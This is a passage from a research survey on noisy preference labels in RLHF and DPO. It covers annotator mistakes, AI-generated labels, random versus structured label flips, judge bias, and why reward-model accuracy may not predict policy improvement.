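Asking annotators to explain their labels may not expose mistakes in a test set. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of responses and then explain some of their choices. In 200 trials, the explanation page secretly presented the rejected response as the person's choice. People noticed 9% of the swaps, and many wrote reasons for preferring a response they hadn't chosen. A test set is more trustworthy if it has several independent judgments per comparison, or answers that someone can check.

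### What AI-made labels can show

Many of the experiments on filtering and label correction use UltraFeedback, whose labels come from a language model's ratings. In the main experiments on PLC-DPO, for example, Cho and colleagues left these labels uncorrected before adding random flips. Such data are useful for comparing training methods but provide little direct evidence about human labels. Ratings from a single model lack the errors people make when tired and the disagreements between annotators about what "helpful" means. Tests on these labels therefore can't show the benefit of a method that depends on differences between annotators, and they may make a method that reinforces a single rater's taste look better than it would on labels from many people.

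AI-made labels also contain mistakes. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that people found only by inspecting the data months after its release. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. Results labelled "0% flips" could therefore come from uncorrected data in which many labels were already wrong.

Even experiments on human datasets can depend on a model's judgments. In the RLTHF experiments, a reward model had reversed some of the human labels. Xu and colleagues justify this by showing that DPO improved more with the altered labels than with the originals on both HH-RLHF and TL;DR. They conclude that the reversals corrected more mistakes than they introduced. That may be true, but the altered labels were also more uniform and may have been closer to the AI judge's preferences.

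A cleaner test would keep the comparisons the same and change only who labels them. Driss and colleagues had Gemini judge all 155,577 pairs on which Arena users had voted, so researchers could run a method on both sets of labels and see whether a gain on the Gemini labels also appears on the human ones.

### Random flips and human mistakes

Flipping labels at random is convenient because the researcher knows exactly which labels are wrong, but human mistakes are less random. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* notes that people disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most disagreements to unclear tasks and matters of style.

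Mistakes can also be concentrated among particular annotators, but inconsistency isn't limited to a few bad ones. Ghafouri and colleagues compared the ratings each person gave to pairs of similar prompts. The typical annotator's ratings differed by at least 15 points on more than half of these pairs in the PRISM dataset and about a third in PluriHarms.

Structured mistakes are harder to average out than random ones. Random flips on tied pairs leave the chance of choosing either response at 50%. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* gives the example of a shift in annotators' condition that raises the chance of choosing one response in such a pair to 53%. If this happens repeatedly with one style of response, the reward model learns a margin of log(0.53/0.47), or 0.12, in favour of that style. Policy training with β = 0.5 then raises the style's odds by 27%. Collecting more labels under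 the same conditions only makes the estimate of the wrong margin more precise.

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) is an early comparison of different kinds of label noise. It used an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and trained a 770-million-parameter policy with DPO on summaries and dialogue. The study tested random flips, Bradley–Terry choices that are wrong mostly on near ties, and random errors added to the rewards. At the same rate of wrong labels, all three reduced the win rate by similar amounts. Adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the noise rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%.

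The remedy depended on the kind of noise. Keeping only comparisons with a predicted preference above 80% removed more than half the data but improved the policy under the second and third kinds. It did not help against random flips. The filter appears to have used only the size of the gap between two responses, without checking whether the label matched it, since the share of random flips stayed the same at every threshold. The researchers had the true rewards, so a filter that checked the labels against them would have caught every flip, and the failure on random flips is a limit of filtering by gap size rather than of filtering in general.

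Newer tests show that the kind of noise can change which method is best. Cho, Kim and Kim trained Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF after flipping labels either at random or to favour shorter responses. The table shows how often the trained model agreed with the test labels. Dr. DPO is an earlier method for noisy data that reduces the influence of comparisons with a high loss.

| Labels flipped | DPO, random | Dr. DPO, random | GAPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr. DPO, by length | GAPO, by length |
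|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 65.4% | 65.6% | 51.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 64.2% | 64.9% | 54.3% | 49.2% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 62.7% | 62.8% | 54.3% | 48.3% | 56.6% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 58.8% | 59.8% | 52.0% | 44.9% | 52.0% |

Dr. DPO beats DPO at every rate of random flips, but it does five to seven points worse than DPO with length-based flips at rates of 20% or more. This is probably because a consistent bias is easy to learn, and once the model has learned it, the biased labels have a low loss and the correct ones look like errors. GAPO does better than Dr. DPO on length-based flips, but at 40% it only ties with DPO. The individual figures are noisy, since DPO's accuracy rises when length-based flips increase from 10% to 20%. These flips are also simulated.

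Wu also tested whether it matters which labels are wrong by flipping the 30% of comparisons with either the smallest or the largest margins. Flipping the close comparisons nearly destroyed the reward signal, while flipping the clear ones left it largely intact. Based on the training loss, flipping the clear ones should do far more damage. If margins depend on one feature and follow a normal distribution, the clearest 30% of comparisons contribute about 58% of the total gradient magnitude at the start of training, and the closest 30% contribute about 7%. The result needs to be replicated before anyone concludes that errors on close comparisons are the most harmful.

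*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that random noise in HelpSteer2's ratings did more harm than a systematic shift. This may be because a shift in how strongly people prefer a response doesn't necessarily change which response they prefer. The paper's noise rates may not be comparable to those in papers that reverse labels. Its "100% random" condition lowered accuracy on RewardBench to 53%, close to chance, which suggests that it replaces labels with random ones instead of reversing them. Replacing 25% of labels this way would reverse only about 12.5% of them.

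Randomly flipped labels can also be a poor explanation for bad results on human data. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* attributes weak performance with the simulated robot hand to noisy labels, because performance on another task fell as the share of randomly flipped labels approached 50%. But the human labels contradicted the programmed reward in more than half of comparisons, which suggests that the annotators used different criteria rather than making random mistakes.

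Some newer methods model labeling mistakes that follow a pattern. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate flip probability for each comparison from its content, and *PORT* (2026) tests its method with random flips and with flips that depend on the margin. Testing on simulated flips of either kind doesn't replace testing on real mistakes. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) worked with the mistakes already in a dataset. It found that the 20% of comparisons with the lowest estimated preference strength harmed the reward model, and that reversing labels it identified as incorrect improved performance on validation data.

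Image researchers have a better tool in datasets where they can identify natural human labeling mistakes. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) describes paying crowd workers to relabel the training images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard datasets that already had reference labels to check the new ones against. Researchers could build a similar preference dataset by pairing ordinary labels with careful expert judgments of the same comparisons, as long as they kept differences in taste separate from mistakes.

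### Judges that share the method's preferences

The 2024 noise study used the same reward model to choose the comparisons and to decide which policy won. The filter therefore matched the evaluation standard exactly, so its gains are probably larger than a developer could get with an imperfect filter.

Overlap between the judge and the training data is often not obvious. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that AI judges favour models trained on data from related models. The judge and the model that generated the data can be the same model, belong to the same family, or inherit one from the other. The same problem arises when a label-correction method's corrections resemble the judge's preferences, which is partly why the win rates of PLC-DPO and RW-DPO are hard to interpret.

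A judge from a different model family helps, though two unrelated judges may both be biased toward long answers. Tasks with checkable answers avoid the problem but cover only some of what people want. A small human evaluation is the most direct check. If people make random errors on 25% of comparisons, a policy that truly wins 60% of the time will appear to win 55%. With 400 judgments, the standard error is 2.5 points, so 55% would be two standard errors above a tie. Collecting these judgments takes extra human work, but researchers need them only to test the method.

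Using one model as both annotator and judge is reasonable if the aim is to study training itself. The model's preferences then define what counts as good, so the experiment can measure how well training optimizes for those preferences, but not whether people would agree with the result.

### Why a more accurate reward model may not improve the policy

Accuracy measures how often a reward model ranks pairs correctly, but policy training also depends on the differences between the scores. Suppose response A is better than B, and B is better than C. One reward model scores them 0.02, 0.01 and 0, ranking every pair correctly. Another scores them 2, 0 and 0.5, wrongly ranking C above B. With β = 0.5, training fully on the first model would raise the odds of A against C by only 4%, while training fully on the second would multiply them by about 20.

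Multiplying every score by a constant would fix the first reward model. It wouldn't help if the scores vary widely overall but are nearly equal for the responses that the policy actually writes. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is then slow, however accurate the reward model is. Their lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement is proportional to the variance of the scores for those responses raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the bound.

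The researchers tested this with Pythia-2.8B on UltraFeedback prompts. The reward model ArmoRM stood in for people, supplying the labels and scoring the policies. The researchers trained five reward models on different mixtures of UltraFeedback responses and responses written by the policy. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. All six used the same overall scale, and the table shows four of them.

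| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the prompts, the policy's true improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from only six reward models, one of which was built to be accurate but ineffective, so the negative figure doesn't mean that accuracy is generally harmful. Razin and colleagues also found that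 with long enough training, a policy trained on an imperfect reward model stopped improving sooner and could get worse.

The first and third rows also show why the choice of test responses matters. The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback would score 13 points higher on a standard test of existing responses, although it is less accurate on responses the policy generates.

Accuracy matters more if the developer uses the reward model only to choose the best of several responses. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, for most of which a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. They also had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses to prompts in mathematics, coding, factual questions and other tasks. The models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their results on these tasks.

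The relationship between a reward model's benchmark score and the policy's performance was much weaker in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 policy. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Very weak reward models produced worse policies, but reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies about as good as the DPO version. Several reward models with higher benchmark scores produced worse policies because they came from a different base model or had trained on different prompts. The researchers reported the best checkpoint across several settings for each reward model, which may have hidden some differences.

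A gain of a few benchmark points, such as the 3.0 points that ResponseRank got from annotator agreement, may have no effect on a policy trained with reinforcement learning. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse policies. Conversely, PLC-DPO and RW-DPO lowered accuracy on clean labels but raised win rates. Testing a method meant to improve a policy therefore requires training one.

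### How researchers tested the main methods

The next table lists the main comparisons behind the methods. Differences in what researchers held fixed explain some of the conflicting results on active selection and affect how far a result applies to human labels. Several methods learned from human labels, but in the main results of all fourteen, the finished policies were evaluated by a model or a benchmark rather than a panel of people. When a win rate isn't corrected for length, part of the gain may come from longer answers.

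| Method | Held fixed | Extra resource | Who made the labels | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information-directed exploration | Prompts and number of labels | Ensemble of 100 small networks | Simulator based on Gemini | Win rate, judged by the same simulator |
| Zhao and Jun's close-call rule | Number of labels | Confidence range for each margin | Crowd workers | Reward-model accuracy and best-of-eight choices |
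| Entropy and reward-gap selection | Number of labels | Scoring of candidate pairs by the policy | Reward models and GPT-5 | Win rate, AI judges |
| Selective DPO | Original dataset, with no random subset | Six scoring models | AI | Win rate, AI judge |
| Smallest reward gaps | Number of comparisons | A model with earlier preference training | People or AI, depending on the dataset | Benchmark accuracy and win rate |
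| Preference variance | Number of prompts | A reward model | Mostly a reward model | Length-controlled win rate |
| Source-Aware Cleaning | Original dataset | Eight reward models | Crowd workers | GPT-4o's verdict on 100 prompts |
| Robust DPO | Labels and flips | An estimate of the flip rate | A classifier, or crowd workers | Classifier score and win rate |
| PLC-DPO | Labels and flips | None beyond the policy | Mostly AI, with random flips in some tests | Win rate, mostly judged by a reward model |
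| RW-DPO | Labels, flips and passes over the data | None beyond the policy | AI, with random flips | Win rate, judged by a reward model |
| Metagradient weighting | Training votes | Target set and repeated training runs | Arena users, with Gemini in one test | Reward-model test loss |
| RGPO | Existing annotations | Annotator records and several labels per comparison | People | Win rate, AI judge |
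| Confidence-weighted weak labels | Total comparisons, with fewer human labels | A small labelling model | People for 30%, a model for the rest | Win rate, judged by a reward model |
| RLTHF | Number of human labels | GPT-4o and a reward model | People, with labels altered by a reward model | Win rate, judged by Claude |
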